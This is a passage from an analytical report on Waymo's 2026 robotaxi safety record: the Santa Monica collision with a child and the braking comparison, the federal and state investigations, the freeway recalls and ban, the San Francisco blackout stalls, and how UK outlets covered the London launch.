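If the Waymo car and the modelled human both braked in the way NIEON does, the human would have been braking for about 0.3 seconds before impact to slow from 17 to 14 mph. The Waymo car would have been braking for about 0.7 seconds to slow from 17 to 6 mph, over roughly two metres more road. A car at 17 mph covers two metres in about a quarter of a second, so Waymo is in effect claiming that its car started braking that much sooner than the human would have. This is believable, since the car is driven by a computer with lidar and a person has to move a foot to the brake.

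Small changes in the modelled response time make a large difference to the result. If the modelled human driver had braked a tenth of a second earlier, the impact speed would have been about 11.5 mph. Braking a tenth of a second later would have made it nearly 16 mph. The 14 mph figure therefore depends on when Waymo's staff judged the surprise to have started. In both cases the modelled driver still hits the girl harder than the Waymo car did, so Waymo's claim about reactions holds despite errors of this size.

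Now change the approach speed. For a car braking at a constant deceleration *a* over a distance *d*:

impact speed² = approach speed² − 2*ad*

For the Waymo car, 2*ad* = 17² − 6² = 253 (in mph squared). A car with the same deceleration (*a*) and braking distance (*d*) would have stopped before touching her from any speed below √253, or about 15.9 mph, which is just over 1 mph slower than the Waymo car was going. Waymo's 17 mph is approximate, but for true speeds between 16.5 and 17.5 mph, the threshold is between about 15.4 and 16.4 mph. A car going 15 mph, the limit that applied 40 feet back, would have stopped in time across that whole range.

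For the modelled human, 2*ad* = 17² − 14² = 93. The table applies both values to other approach speeds.

| Approach speed | Impact speed, braking as the Waymo car did | Impact speed, braking as the modelled human did |
|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 19 mph | 23 mph |
| 20 mph | 12 mph | 18 mph |
| 17 mph | 6 mph | 14 mph |
| 15 mph | stops | 11 mph |
| 12 mph | stops | 7 mph |
| 10 mph | stops | 3 mph |

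On these figures, a human with ordinary attentive reactions would have matched the Waymo car's 6 mph by approaching at about 11 mph. The real threshold was probably higher, because the table holds the braking distance fixed, while a slower car covers less ground before the driver reacts and so has more road left for braking. If the driver took 0.8 seconds to start braking, for example, approaching at about 14 mph would have been enough. Faster drivers would have used up more of the road before braking, so the 23 mph in the top row is too low.

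Timing could also have changed the outcome. The girl was crossing from the car's left to its right, and the front-right corner hit her, so she was nearly clear. A car holding 15 mph over the last 40 feet before the impact point would have taken about 0.2 seconds longer than one at a steady 17 mph. A child running at three metres a second covers 60 centimetres in that time, perhaps enough to get past. A much faster car might also have missed her by passing before she stepped out, but when a collision does happen, its severity still depends on speed.

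### Whether the car was cautious enough

NHTSA opened its preliminary evaluation, PE26001, to find out whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" given that it was near the school at drop-off time, with young pedestrians around. The agency said it expected to examine how Waymo intends its cars to behave in and around school zones, including whether they keep to posted speed limits, and what the car did after the impact. The evaluation covers an estimated 3,067 vehicles, so any defect the agency finds would concern the whole fleet running the fifth-generation system.

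In the terms Waymo's researchers use, these questions are about conflict avoidance, while the 14 mph comparison is about collision avoidance. Waymo can be right that its car braked sooner than a person would have, and NHTSA can still be right to ask why the car was doing 17 mph beside that queue. When Waymo first presented the model, Safe Autonomy's blog post *The NIEON Driver Benchmark and the Two-Sided Coin for AV safety* (2022) similarly argued that a safe driver has to be good at avoiding crashes and also has to avoid making unnecessary mistakes.

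After the collision, Koopman argued in Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026) that a careful, competent driver would have adjusted to the chaos of school drop-off and so avoided the panic stop, or taken another route. He noted that old drivers have much better safety records than young ones despite their slower reflexes. In *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, he extends the argument to companies that say physics made a crash inevitable. He writes that such claims can "ring hollow" once one considers how a careful driver would have responded to the risk in the surroundings.

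His suggestion of another route is weaker for the trip to the school, because the car had a passenger to drop off there. It is stronger for the trip away, when the car was empty and a slower drive or a detour would not have delayed a passenger. A taxi driver leaving a school at 8:30 in the morning has a reason to hurry to the next fare, but a company can set a rule that makes all its empty cars crawl past school queues.

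In its 2022 post, Waymo said that its simulated car prevented more than half of the avoidable fatal collisions in the Chandler study without any urgent manoeuvre, for example by slowing early for another vehicle's turn. If that kind of foresight is part of the company's safety case, it is reasonable to ask whether the car showed any on 24th Street. Its speed of 17 mph in a 25 mph zone might be evidence that it did, or the car might have been picking up speed after its turn.

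Waymo's defenders also have a good argument, based on how people really drive. Billy Riggs, a professor at the University of San Francisco who directs a programme on autonomous vehicles and cities, told KQED that Waymo's cars follow the speed limit, unlike many humans in a school zone, and that the collision "would have been a lot more severe at a higher speed". The table supports his point. An attentive driver doing a legal 25 mph would have hit the girl at 23 mph or more, with around 15 times the energy of the actual impact, and a distracted driver might not have braked at all.

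The Autopian's *A Self-Driving Waymo Hit A Kid* asked whether it is reasonable to expect an automated car to avoid accidents that a human would probably have had. It probably isn't if the test is whether the cars improve on current traffic. NHTSA, however, has to decide whether the system has a defect that poses an unreasonable risk, and other drivers' bad habits are a poor excuse for such a defect. If a small and predictable change in speed near schools would have prevented this collision, Waymo could make that change across its fleet, whatever humans do. Trips would then be slower on a few streets for a couple of hours a day.

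Opinion outside the agencies was divided. Santa Monica Next's *Waymo Says Autonomous System Reduced Impact Speed in Santa Monica Crash* (2026) reported mounting criticism from labour leaders, and calls for a suspension. According to College Towns' *Waymo Hits a Kid Walking to School*, whose author visited the site, critics treated the collision as proof of a dangerous experiment on public streets, while defenders celebrated it as evidence that the technology was safer than a human driver. A single collision is not enough evidence for either conclusion.

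The most helpful evidence would be the video, which Waymo already holds. Missy Cummings, a former senior safety adviser at NHTSA who now runs a robotics centre at George Mason University, told Axios that Waymo should share it, including footage of what the girl was doing before she emerged. The video would show how much of the queue and the school traffic the car could see, and for how long.

In June 2026, Waymo (2026) announced ReD, a reference model developed with the Dutch university TU Delft and published in *Nature Communications*. It is better suited to the comparison because, unlike NIEON, it can represent a driver who anticipates a risk and acts before a conflict starts. Waymo did not apply ReD to the Santa Monica collision in the announcement, but it released the research code for academic use, so outsiders could attempt the comparison if they had the crash data. The result would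 depend on how cautious they assumed a competent driver would be near a school, which is close to the question NHTSA is trying to answer.

### After the impact, and where the inquiries stand

NHTSA's interest in what the car did after impact has received less attention. On the public evidence, the car responded well. It stayed where it was until the remote agent had called 911, then waited at the kerb for the police. However, staying in place is not always the right response. KQED describes an incident in Scottsdale, Arizona, in November 2025, when a Waymo car stopped on the foot of a teenage passenger who was getting out and remained there until emergency crews lifted it. Waymo said the teenager had opened the door while the car was travelling at 35 mph and tried to leave before it had stopped.

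KQED also found in federal records that the Santa Monica collision was the second time a Waymo car had made contact with a child, which contradicts the headline of Semafor's *Waymo strikes child in first reported human accident* (2026). Waymo told Semafor that it had given the details to a local journalist on the day of the crash, but the wider public heard nothing until the blog post five days later. Semafor also cited the case of Cruise, General Motors' self-driving unit, where regulators found discrepancies in the company's reporting of an accident. No one has reported anything similar about Waymo's account of Santa Monica.

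NHTSA has since asked for much more than Waymo has made public. Its questions appear in Waymo's written reply, which the agency published without Waymo's answers. NHTSA asked how many times each car had driven through a school zone and how often it had picked up or dropped off passengers in one. It also asked how Waymo maps school zones and decides which speed limit applies, whether this varies from place to place, and how the cars recognise children and groups of children. Finally, it requested video from the 30 seconds before contact and a rendering of the car's planned path and its predictions of where other road users would go. That rendering could show whether the software had allowed for a hidden pedestrian or reacted only once it detected one.

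Neither federal inquiry had published any findings by early December 2026. NHTSA's eight-month target for PE26001 passed at the end of September, and the agency has announced no recall, engineering analysis or closure. The NTSB is still investigating the crash as case HWY26FH008 and has not determined a probable cause. If its investigation takes the 12 to 24 months that Koopman expected for the school bus investigation, the final report will come in 2027 or at the start of 2028. California's Department of Motor Vehicles and highway patrol also met Waymo to review the crash, and the department told KQED that it was working with both federal agencies.

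## The Miami launch during open investigations

Waymo opened its Miami service on Thursday 22 January 2026, the day before one of its cars hit the girl in Santa Monica. Waymo (2026) announced that nearly 10,000 residents had signed up and that it would invite them on a rolling basis. The first zone covered the Design District, Wynwood, Brickell and Coral Gables, and Waymo planned to add Miami International Airport "soon".

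The announcement does not mention fares, but TTNews reported that Waymo was inviting "paying riders", so the service was apparently commercial from the first day. Dahlberg (2026), in *Waymo is now taking on riders in Miami*, described the first users as a select group and noted that the cars would stay off highways for now. Waymo did not disclose how many people were in the group or how many cars would serve them.

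Miami was Waymo's sixth city, after San Francisco, Los Angeles, Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta, which CBS News had listed two months earlier. Waymo served 60 square miles there, less than half of the 140 it served in Austin that January, according to the Miami Herald's *Want to ride in a driverless vehicle?* Waymo planned to open in about a dozen cities during 2026. When it later added Denver, San Diego and Tampa, it put its total at 14 cities.

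Only one federal investigation was open when the first passengers got in, NHTSA's evaluation of Waymo's cars around school buses.

### Why NHTSA could not hold up the launch

Waymo did not need NHTSA's approval to launch in Miami, because the agency does not license taxi services. American manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and NHTSA investigates afterwards if it suspects a defect. A preliminary evaluation does not restrict a company's operations while it is open.

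The school bus recall did not keep any cars off the road either, because Waymo had finished updating them before it filed the report.

### What Florida requires

State law governs who may run a driverless taxi, and Florida has few requirements. The main rules are in section 316.85 of its statutes, the Florida Senate's *Autonomous vehicles; operation; compliance with traffic and motor vehicle laws; testing* (2024). A fully autonomous vehicle needs no licensed human operator, and the law treats the ADS as the operator. A company offering rides must carry insurance and follow the state's ride-hailing rules, except those that relate only to human drivers.

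Another section requires the car to be capable of obeying the state's traffic laws and, if the ADS fails, of reaching a reasonably safe state, for example by stopping with its hazard lights on. Neither section requires a company to apply for a permit or submit evidence of safety before its first ride. The Miami Herald described Waymo's service as "not subject to routine regulation by any government agency".

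The defect Waymo had just reported, which involved stopped school buses, did not necessarily prevent it from meeting the traffic-law requirement, because a car can be capable of obeying the law and still break it sometimes. Waymo could also point to its completed repair.

Florida also forbids local governments from adding their own requirements. In Waymo's announcement, Miami-Dade County Commission chairman Anthony Rodriguez looked forward to "ensuring these operations meet our high standards for safety, transparency, and accountability", but the county could not make such standards binding. Airports have slightly more say, because section 316.85 lets them charge reasonable fees and choose where the cars wait and pick up passengers.

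Before the launch, one legislator filed a bill on 9 January to change the law. The Florida House of Representatives' *An act relating to autonomous vehicle safety* (2026) would have required a licensed human operator in any autonomous vehicle carrying passengers for hire, which would have ended driverless taxi services in the state from 1 July. The bill died in a subcommittee on 13 March, according to the Florida Senate's *HB 1469* (2026).

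### California's permits

In California, a company needs permission from two agencies. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment (public use), and it approves the area where the cars may run. The California Public Utilities Commission regulates the passenger service.

The California DMV enlarged Waymo's permitted area on 21 November 2025, but Waymo still needed approval from the California Public Utilities Commission before it could carry passengers in San Diego, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*. In August 2026, the commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) approved Waymo's updated passenger safety plan for a larger area and a new vehicle, the Ojai. The DMV had already approved both the area and the vehicle.

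A permit system does not guarantee that expansion will wait for an investigation. California's DMV granted the November 2025 enlargement five weeks after NHTSA opened its school bus evaluation. But California can later narrow or withdraw its permission. Cruise lost its deployment and driverless testing permits, according to a California State Assembly paper. In April 2026 the DMV adopted new regulations that increased its oversight of the industry, according to its *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), and it restricted Waymo less than seven months later.

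### The freeway restriction

The restriction followed a fault that Waymo had already tried to repair. In April 2026, Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into freeway construction zones six times. On 18 May, seven more cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes where construction was under way. Waymo described these events in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which covers 3,871 vehicles. SFist (2026) reported that Waymo suspended freeway rides in the Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix and Miami. Waymo had therefore added freeway rides in Miami within four months of its launch there.

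Waymo gave two causes. Sometimes the software did not recognise the construction zone, and sometimes it put avoiding another freeway hazard ahead of staying out of the zone. The second cause resembles the school bus fault, in which the software also ranked two reasonable aims in the wrong order, putting clearing the way ahead of staying still.

The new software was meant to recognise construction zones better, give them higher priority and slow the car when it might be inside one. Waymo began returning cars to freeways on 25 June and had updated every car capable of driverless operation by 29 June.

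Waymo's cars kept entering closed lanes. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the recall documents Waymo filed in November list eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. That is 11 in 40 days, compared with 13 in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May. The fleet had grown, so the rate per freeway mile may have fallen, but that is hard to tell without the mileage for each period.

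Two events prompted the DMV to act. Three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. Another car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately holding back traffic on Interstate 280, and drove briefly onto the shoulder before police blocked it. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* dates the Burlingame closure to 5 November and the Interstate 280 incident to the next day. The recall documents, with three entries on 9 November, suggest a later date, as does KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, which on 17 November placed both events in the previous week.

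On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways, calling their operation there "an imminent hazard to public safety". The order became public six days later. It applied to both the deployment and driverless testing permits, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). Waymo replied that the Route 101 incident had involved no injuries or collisions and that it was working with the state to resume freeway driving, according to Paoletto's *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026).

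Waymo also paused freeway rides in the other places that had them, which were Phoenix, Austin and Miami (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). California's order has no force in Florida, so the pause in Miami was Waymo's own decision. The company kept its service running on ordinary streets and continued to test on freeways with people behind the wheel.

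Within days, Waymo filed two recalls, Sinkewicz (2026) reported in *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*. One is for the closed freeway lanes, and the other is for cars that did not stay stopped when police were directing traffic by hand. Each covers 4,488 vehicles, apparently the whole driverless fleet. Rivers reported that Waymo had fixed one of the faults with new software before filing, and that the other still had no remedy on 30 November. For now, Waymo is keeping its cars off freeways to avoid the closed lanes.

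The DMV will lift its restriction only when Waymo shows that its corrective action works. Potter reported that the agency wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards, and that it has not set a timetable. The DMV had not announced an end to the restriction by early December 2026.

### The San Francisco power cut

Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the autumn closed-lane incidents, so they would not raise its crash rate. On 20 December 2025, a month before the Miami launch, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. What happened during the outage would not raise the crash rate either.

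Waymo programs its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and then take turns. Sometimes a car also requests confirmation from remote assistance that it can go. Waymo said in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day but made so many requests at once that a backlog formed. It later told the state utilities commission that requests began to far exceed their usual volume at about 5 p.m. Some cars waited at junctions for an answer, adding to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. and began parking the cars or calling them back to depots.

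Local News Matters reported that over 1,500 cars became inoperable. That is more likely the number of stoppages, because Sky News put Waymo's Bay Area fleet at only about 1,000 cars the following month, and one car could stall more than once. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that two weeks before the Miami launch, Waymo representative Jack Stoddard declined to tell officials how many cars had stalled, citing trade secrets. Waymo later shared data on stoppages with the commission.

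The city's emergency services had trouble reaching the company. Mary Ellen Carroll, the head of the city's emergency management department, told a hearing in March 2026 that staff had called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and once spent 53 minutes on hold. According to The Voice of San Francisco, Carroll said city responders had to move many of the stalled cars themselves and had become "a default roadside assistance for these vehicles". San Francisco told the utilities commission that the cars had directly affected the fire department's response in three events.

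A crash rate leaves all this out because a car stalled at a junction has not crashed. If it delays a fire engine, Waymo's crash figures will not include the resulting harm. Ordinary collisions mostly happen one at a time, but Waymo's cars share software and a pool of remote agents, so a single event can stop many of them at once. A larger fleet can then block more streets.

Waymo apologised at the March hearing, according to SFCTA, the county's transport authority. It had already promised to send its cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively, and to improve its emergency procedures. These changes might prevent a similar backlog, but cars can stall for other reasons. KQED's *‘Waymo’ Coordination Needed* reported that several Waymo cars ran out of battery in heavy San Francisco traffic during the Fourth of July celebrations in 2026 and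 had to be towed.

### Whether Waymo should have kept expanding

Waymo's critics think it is growing faster than it can correct known faults. After the power cut, Shane Gusman, the director of Teamsters California, called handing the roads to autonomous vehicles "premature and dangerous" (Fortune, 2025). The Teamsters represent truck drivers, whose jobs automation threatens, but Koopman has no such stake and reached a related conclusion. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), he argued that regulators should respond to a mishandled blackout by requiring proof that the cars could cope with an earthquake.

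Waymo's own account of the power cut provides some of the best support for the critics. The company wrote that it had introduced the confirmation requests early in its deployment and was now refining them "to match our current scale", which means the fleet had outgrown the procedure before the power cut exposed the problem.

Heavy rain is another example. In its Miami announcement, Waymo said its technology could handle "sudden tropical downpours". Less than four months later it filed a recall because its cars might slow but not stop for a flooded lane on faster roads, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Later in May it suspended service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas during extreme weather.

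Waymo argues that its cars hurt fewer people than human drivers do, so delaying expansion would also lead to injuries. When it opened in Miami, it claimed a tenfold reduction in serious-injury crashes. By September 2026, it estimated that its cars had prevented 841 injury-causing crashes over 270 million miles, or about three per million miles. If that estimate is right and new cities are like the old ones, each million miles of postponed service would mean about three more injury-causing crashes. Waymo had also entered Miami cautiously, with a year of testing, a small zone and no freeways.

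As with the school buses in Austin, this supports running the service in general more than running it in conditions where Waymo knows its cars make mistakes. The DMV separated the two questions when it barred Waymo from freeways but left city streets open to it. Florida law gives Miami-Dade County no power to impose such a limit, so the county could only have asked for one, as the Austin school district did.

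## The London announcement and how UK outlets reported the US investigations

Waymo held its London event at the London Transport Museum on the evening of 28 January 2026, six days after it opened in Miami and five days after its car hit the girl in Santa Monica. Guests could sit in one of the company's Jaguars, and the local transport minister, Lilian Greenwood, welcomed the plan. Waymo gave more precise dates for a service it had first announced in October and cited its US safety record as a reason to trust it. Few London reports on the event mentioned that US agencies were investigating the company.

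### The promised dates

Ben Loewenstein, Waymo's head of policy and government affairs for the UK and Europe, set out the timetable, but outlets reported two different opening dates. Road Safety GB and Auto Express' *Look out London* reported that Waymo hoped to open to the public as soon as September. The Independent's *Waymo announces ambitious timeline for London launch of its driverless taxis* gave the fourth quarter, which starts in October, and noted that Waymo had previously promised only 2026. Both can be right if September was the earliest date and the fourth quarter was the target. Waymo spokesperson Ethan Teicher told Sky News that opening was "contingent on government approvals", in a report carried by the Yorkshire news site This is the Coast.

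Accounts of the April pilot differed more. In *Self-driving cars could arrive by September*, written for GB News, Visavadia (2026) expected Waymo to test the technology with passengers under controlled conditions. *Waymo's driverless robotaxis will hit London streets later this year*, published by the IET, a British engineering body, also predicted passengers, but only once Waymo had its safety and regulatory approvals. Sky News instead described three phases: people would drive the cars to map the streets, the cars would then drive themselves with a safety driver, and the public would ride only after that, in driverless cars.

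A driverless pilot in April was unlikely from the start because the government planned to change the regulations in the second half of 2026, according to Road Safety GB. But Britain opened its legal route to driverless taxis in May, according to Popa's *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (2026). In April, Waymo announced a smaller step. Its cars had begun driving themselves in London with a person still in the driver's seat, according to Sky News' *Autonomous robo-taxis now driving themselves on British streets* (2026).

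In January the project was still at the mapping stage, with about 24 cars covering 19 of London's 32 boroughs. Teicher said the service would begin in a small area, but did not say where. People drove the cars manually until that spring, according to Sky News. Auto Express and Road Safety GB both wrote that safety drivers were operating the cars, which could suggest that the cars were already driving themselves.

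When the conversation turned to London's pedestrians, Waymo's Teicher cited jaywalkers in San Francisco and other American cities, and added that "in the UK, our pedestrian behaviour is tested and proven". Waymo's software had not yet driven on London's streets, so any proof had to come from other cities or simulation. The Santa Monica collision, which Waymo had not yet made public, involved this kind of pedestrian, a child who came out between stationary cars.

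### What Waymo and Greenwood said about safety

Waymo's main claim at the event was that its American cars had 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers over the same distance. TIME's *Why Waymo's London launch matters*, a newsletter by a Londoner who attended, quoted Loewenstein as saying "our record really speaks for itself". Euronews's *London's iconic black cabs face robot competition as Waymo begins trialling robotaxis* (de Kerchove, 2026) also reported a 92% reduction in crashes that injured pedestrians. Nicole Gavel, Waymo's head of business development and strategic partnerships, told Sky News that the cars had a "superhuman level of perception".

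Waymo had almost certainly used the same pedestrian figure two weeks earlier, in mid-January. The Independent's *Waymo hits child near California elementary school in latest mishap* (2026) recalls that a spokesperson answered a question about the Austin school bus violations by citing "12x fewer" crashes with injuries to pedestrians. One twelfth of the human rate is a 92% reduction. Like the injury figure Waymo had given CBS News, this statistic doesn't address the school bus violations.

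Greenwood said the government "must be in the driving seat" and was "definitely not cutting corners", though it was "accelerating" towards automated vehicles on British roads. The next day she wrote on X that Waymo's plan was a vote of confidence in the Automated Vehicles Act, the law under which Britain will approve such cars, and that it could transform road safety. The news agency AFP reported the post in a story eNCA published as *Waymo gears up to launch robotaxis in London this year*.

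Her main safety argument, as Visavadia reported it, was that automated vehicles don't get tired or distracted and don't drive under the influence. James Gibson, the director of Road Safety GB, said much the same after attending. The argument is sound because those are common causes of crashes, but the US investigations concern other kinds of failure. Distraction does not explain why Waymo's cars drove past school buses in Austin, and in the Santa Monica case NHTSA is asking whether the car was cautious enough.

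Greenwood also said that every self-driving vehicle on British roads must meet strict safety and security standards, including protection from hacking. This is more relevant to the American cases because British officials could ask about them during the approval process.

None of the reports from the event quotes Greenwood or Waymo's staff on the US investigations, though someone may have raised the subject without it being reported. Greenwood could have known about the two school bus inquiries, which were public, but there is no evidence that she knew about the collision.

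### The order of publication

The London reports and the news of the collision came out within about a day of each other. The table gives the times in GMT (London time).

| Time (GMT) | What happened or appeared |
|---|---|
| Wednesday 28 January, evening | Waymo's event at the museum |
| Late Wednesday in the US, very probably the early hours of Thursday in London | Waymo's post about the collision |
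| Thursday 29 January, 04:15 | Sky News' London report, on Coast FM's site |
| Thursday, 11:37 | GB News' London report |
| Thursday, by 11:51 | The Independent's short bulletin on London |
| Thursday, before 21:12 | NHTSA's notice of its investigation |
| Friday 30 January, by 00:35 | The Independent's story on the collision |
| Friday, 09:46 | Road Safety GB's report of the event |

Waymo's post came before NHTSA's notice, according to Insurance Journal, which reported that the agency disclosed the investigation on Thursday. The notice was out by the time Bloomberg updated *Waymo Probed After Robotaxi Hit Child Near Elementary School* (2026), which quotes it, and probably appeared some hours earlier, during the American working day.

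It is harder to tell whether Waymo's post came before the first London reports. Coast FM published the Sky News text at 04:15 on Thursday, which was 11:15 p.m. on Wednesday in Washington and 8:15 p.m. in California. "Late Wednesday" could mean before or after that. The post was already up when GB News published at 11:37, but NHTSA's notice probably was not, since it was 6:37 a.m. in Washington.

Reporters who wrote up the event that night therefore had little chance of including the collision. Those who published later on Thursday morning could have found it on Waymo's blog. Road Safety GB published on Friday morning, after US and UK news outlets had covered the crash.

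This sequence is not evidence that Waymo withheld news of the crash until after its London event. An evening with a minister and display cars takes time to arrange, so Waymo had very likely set the date before the crash. It also reported the crash to NHTSA on the day it happened.

### What the reports included

The table below compares a sample of ten reports on Waymo's London plan, and a different sample might give a different picture. Not all come from British outlets, since AFP is French, TIME is American and Euronews covers Europe as a whole.

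| Report | School bus inquiries | Child in Santa Monica | Recall | Miami |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City AM | In the headline and a section of the text | No | Describes the software update but doesn't call it a recall | Near the top |
| The Independent, full report | Only a video caption about a car passing a bus | No | No | One paragraph |
| The Independent, short bulletin | No | No | No | Last point |
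| Sky News, via This is the Coast | No | No | No | In a quoted list of cities |
| Visavadia, GB News | No | No | No | No |
| de Kerchove, Euronews | No | No | No | In a list of cities |
| AFP, via eNCA | No | No | No | No |
| TIME | No | No | No | No |
| Auto Express | No | No | No | No |
| Road Safety GB | No | No | No | No |

The BBC's report also left out the investigations, though it did mention malfunctions and trapped passengers in the American service.

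*Waymo accelerates London rollout despite US safety probe*, from the London business newspaper City AM, is the exception. It named both agencies, described the school bus violations and the update to more than 3,000 cars, and reported Waymo's reply that there had been no collisions. It also suggested that the US probes might play a "decisive role" in British regulators' confidence. The article must have appeared after 23 January, when the NTSB announced its school bus investigation. It mentioned neither the collision nor the museum event, so it probably appeared before the other reports in the table. If so, a London newspaper had already connected the school bus inquiries with Waymo's British plans when the other journalists wrote their reports.

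City AM wrongly presents the software update as Waymo's response to both investigations. The NTSB opened its investigation two months after Waymo finished installing the update, because violations had continued. Readers of City AM's account could think the update had resolved the problem.

The text of The Independent's full London report did not mention an investigation, although its newsroom had confirmed with the Austin school district two weeks earlier, on 14 January, that there were 24 alleged violations. The report included a video of a Waymo car passing an Austin school bus, but the text did not explain it. The text did mention the Miami launch, which it placed "earlier this week" although Waymo had opened there the previous Thursday. The Independent's five-point summary, *Waymo reveals date for London driverless taxi launch*, also mentioned Miami but left out the bus.

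The Independent then covered the collision and the Austin violations in a story that did not mention London. The Guardian and IBTimes UK (*Waymo Admits One of Their Robotaxi's Hit a Child in California*) also ran separate stories about the collision. British readers who read only about the London launch would not have learned of it.

TIME's omission matters more than most because its newsletter itself judged Waymo's safety. It called the service "remarkably safe" so far and described robotaxis as a rare case of technology regulation working properly. The two open federal investigations into Waymo were relevant to both claims. They might have supported the praise for regulators, since NHTSA had obtained a recall. But the newsletter also described companies waiting for government approval, which fits Britain better than Florida, where Waymo had just opened without needing a permit.

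De Kerchove answered the question in the heading "Is it safe?" with Waymo's figures, attributing them to the company. Sky News likewise wrote that Waymo "emphasised" its safety record, but attributing a claim does not tell readers what evidence there is against it.

### The criticism that did appear

The London reports did raise doubts, mostly about conditions in London itself, such as its narrow streets and its pedestrians. Many of these doubts came from Steve McNamara, the general secretary of the Licensed Taxi Drivers Association. He has an interest in the matter because his members stand to lose business to Waymo, but some of his objections were good.

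McNamara asked de Kerchove how a Waymo car would cope with a road closure missing from the mapping apps, when a police officer is telling drivers to turn round. Waymo's two recalls of November 2026 concerned closed freeway lanes and police directing traffic by hand. He had identified two things that Waymo's cars would get wrong on American roads that year, although neither fault exactly matched his scenario and the lane closures were on freeways rather than city streets.

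McNamara also told AFP that robotaxis are less autonomous than companies suggest, because people step in remotely when things go wrong. The Austin incident of 12 January, in which a remote agent gave a car the wrong answer about a school bus, is a good example, but neither he nor AFP could have cited it because the NTSB did not publish its account until March. Auto Express wrongly reported that Waymo's remote staff can "control the vehicle", when they can only advise it.

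### Possible reasons for the omissions

The earliest reports didn't mention the collision because of their timing. NHTSA's school bus inquiry had been public since October, so timing doesn't explain why the school bus inquiries were left out, though there are other ordinary explanations.

School buses may have seemed irrelevant to British readers. Drivers in Britain have no general duty to stop for a school bus, so a journalist would have had to use space in a short news story to explain the American law before explaining how Waymo broke it. Several of the reports did have space for the government's estimate that the industry could bring 38,000 jobs and £42 billion by 2035.

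Some of the coverage also reused text written before the event. The Independent ended with a quotation by Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, from the company's October announcement. Road Safety GB's closing sentence, on "over one hundred million" miles and more than ten million rides, matches a sentence in the same announcement, which explains why its figures were lower than those Waymo was citing by January. Auto Express reused passages from its earlier story, *No way yes Waymo driverless taxis are coming to London next year*. The October announcement predates NHTSA's school bus evaluation, so text copied from it would not have mentioned the inquiry.

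Newsrooms also divide up their work, so a transport or technology reporter in London may cover a launch while an American colleague covers a crash, and neither has to read the other's story. Reprints can also omit material. The Star's *Waymo gears up to launch robotaxis in London this year*, a Malaysian reprint of the AFP story, includes only the opening. Its photograph shows a Waymo car in Austin on 15 January, the day after the second school bus violation there in three days, but the caption doesn't mention the violations.

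An article about the London plan could cover the investigations briefly. Carscoops, a motoring website, reported the plan and added in a couple of sentences that NHTSA had opened an investigation that week after a Waymo car struck a child.

The other outlets do not seem to have added the cases later. On 19 February, The Independent's full London report still did not mention the collision, which the outlet had covered three weeks earlier. GB News' report had no update notice in April, and in May de Kerchove's report still gave only Waymo's figures on safety. This is normal, since news sites seldom update old stories except to correct mistakes, but people who find these reports through a search months later will get the same incomplete account.

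### Coverage later in 2026

In April, when Waymo's cars began driving themselves in London, Sky News again reported the company's safety claim without mentioning the US inquiries. Waymo now put the reduction in serious and fatal crashes at 92%, up from 90% in January. By then the NTSB had published its preliminary accounts of the Austin and Santa Monica cases, and another Waymo car had passed an Austin school bus in March. Sky News balanced the company's claim with a poll on whether British people would ride in the cars.

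In September, coverage focused on the delay. On the 3rd, Uber and the British company Wayve opened what Associated Press' *Robotaxi service debuts on London's busy streets* (2026) called the city's first self-driving taxi service. The cars were not driverless, and Popa explained that their private hire licences legally require a human driver and that no one had yet used the new permit for driverless services. Kersley (2026), in *Why driverless taxis aren’t coming to London this year*, counted 12 of these cars on an app with 45,000 other licensed drivers.

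Anonymous sources had told the Financial Times that Transport for London (TfL), the city's transport authority, was delaying the companies by refusing to produce the guidelines they needed. After two weeks of interviews, Kersley thought the causes were more complicated and included infighting at TfL, the limits of the technology and a power struggle at City Hall involving the Green Party. The September opening Waymo had hoped for fell through, and the press explained this mostly by events in London.

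The British motoring press returned to American safety problems in November. On the 9th, Claims Journal carried Reuters' story on the recall query into Waymo's school bus repair. On the 18th, Auto Express asked in a headline what Waymo's withdrawal from US motorways meant for the UK (Robinson (2026), in *Waymo takes autonomous taxis off US motorways*). The magazine's January report on the London plan had not mentioned the American investigations. British readers could follow the withdrawal more easily than the school bus cases, because Britain has motorways and Waymo had stopped a service.

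This handful of reports from a whole year is too few to establish a trend. Nothing in them suggests that the inquiries involving children became a regular part of British coverage. Auto Express made the connection with Britain only after California had barred the cars from its freeways.

### British opinion on driverless taxis

YouGov conducted the poll that Sky News cited in April, surveying 1,000 adults in Great Britain on 14 October 2025. It had asked 1,002 Americans similar questions on 29 August.

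| Answer | Great Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Not comfortable in a driverless taxi in any conditions | 59% | 53% |
| Comfortable only in good weather | 22% | 29% |
| Comfortable whatever the conditions | 12% | 11% |
| Would choose a human driver at equal cost and convenience | 85% | 78% |
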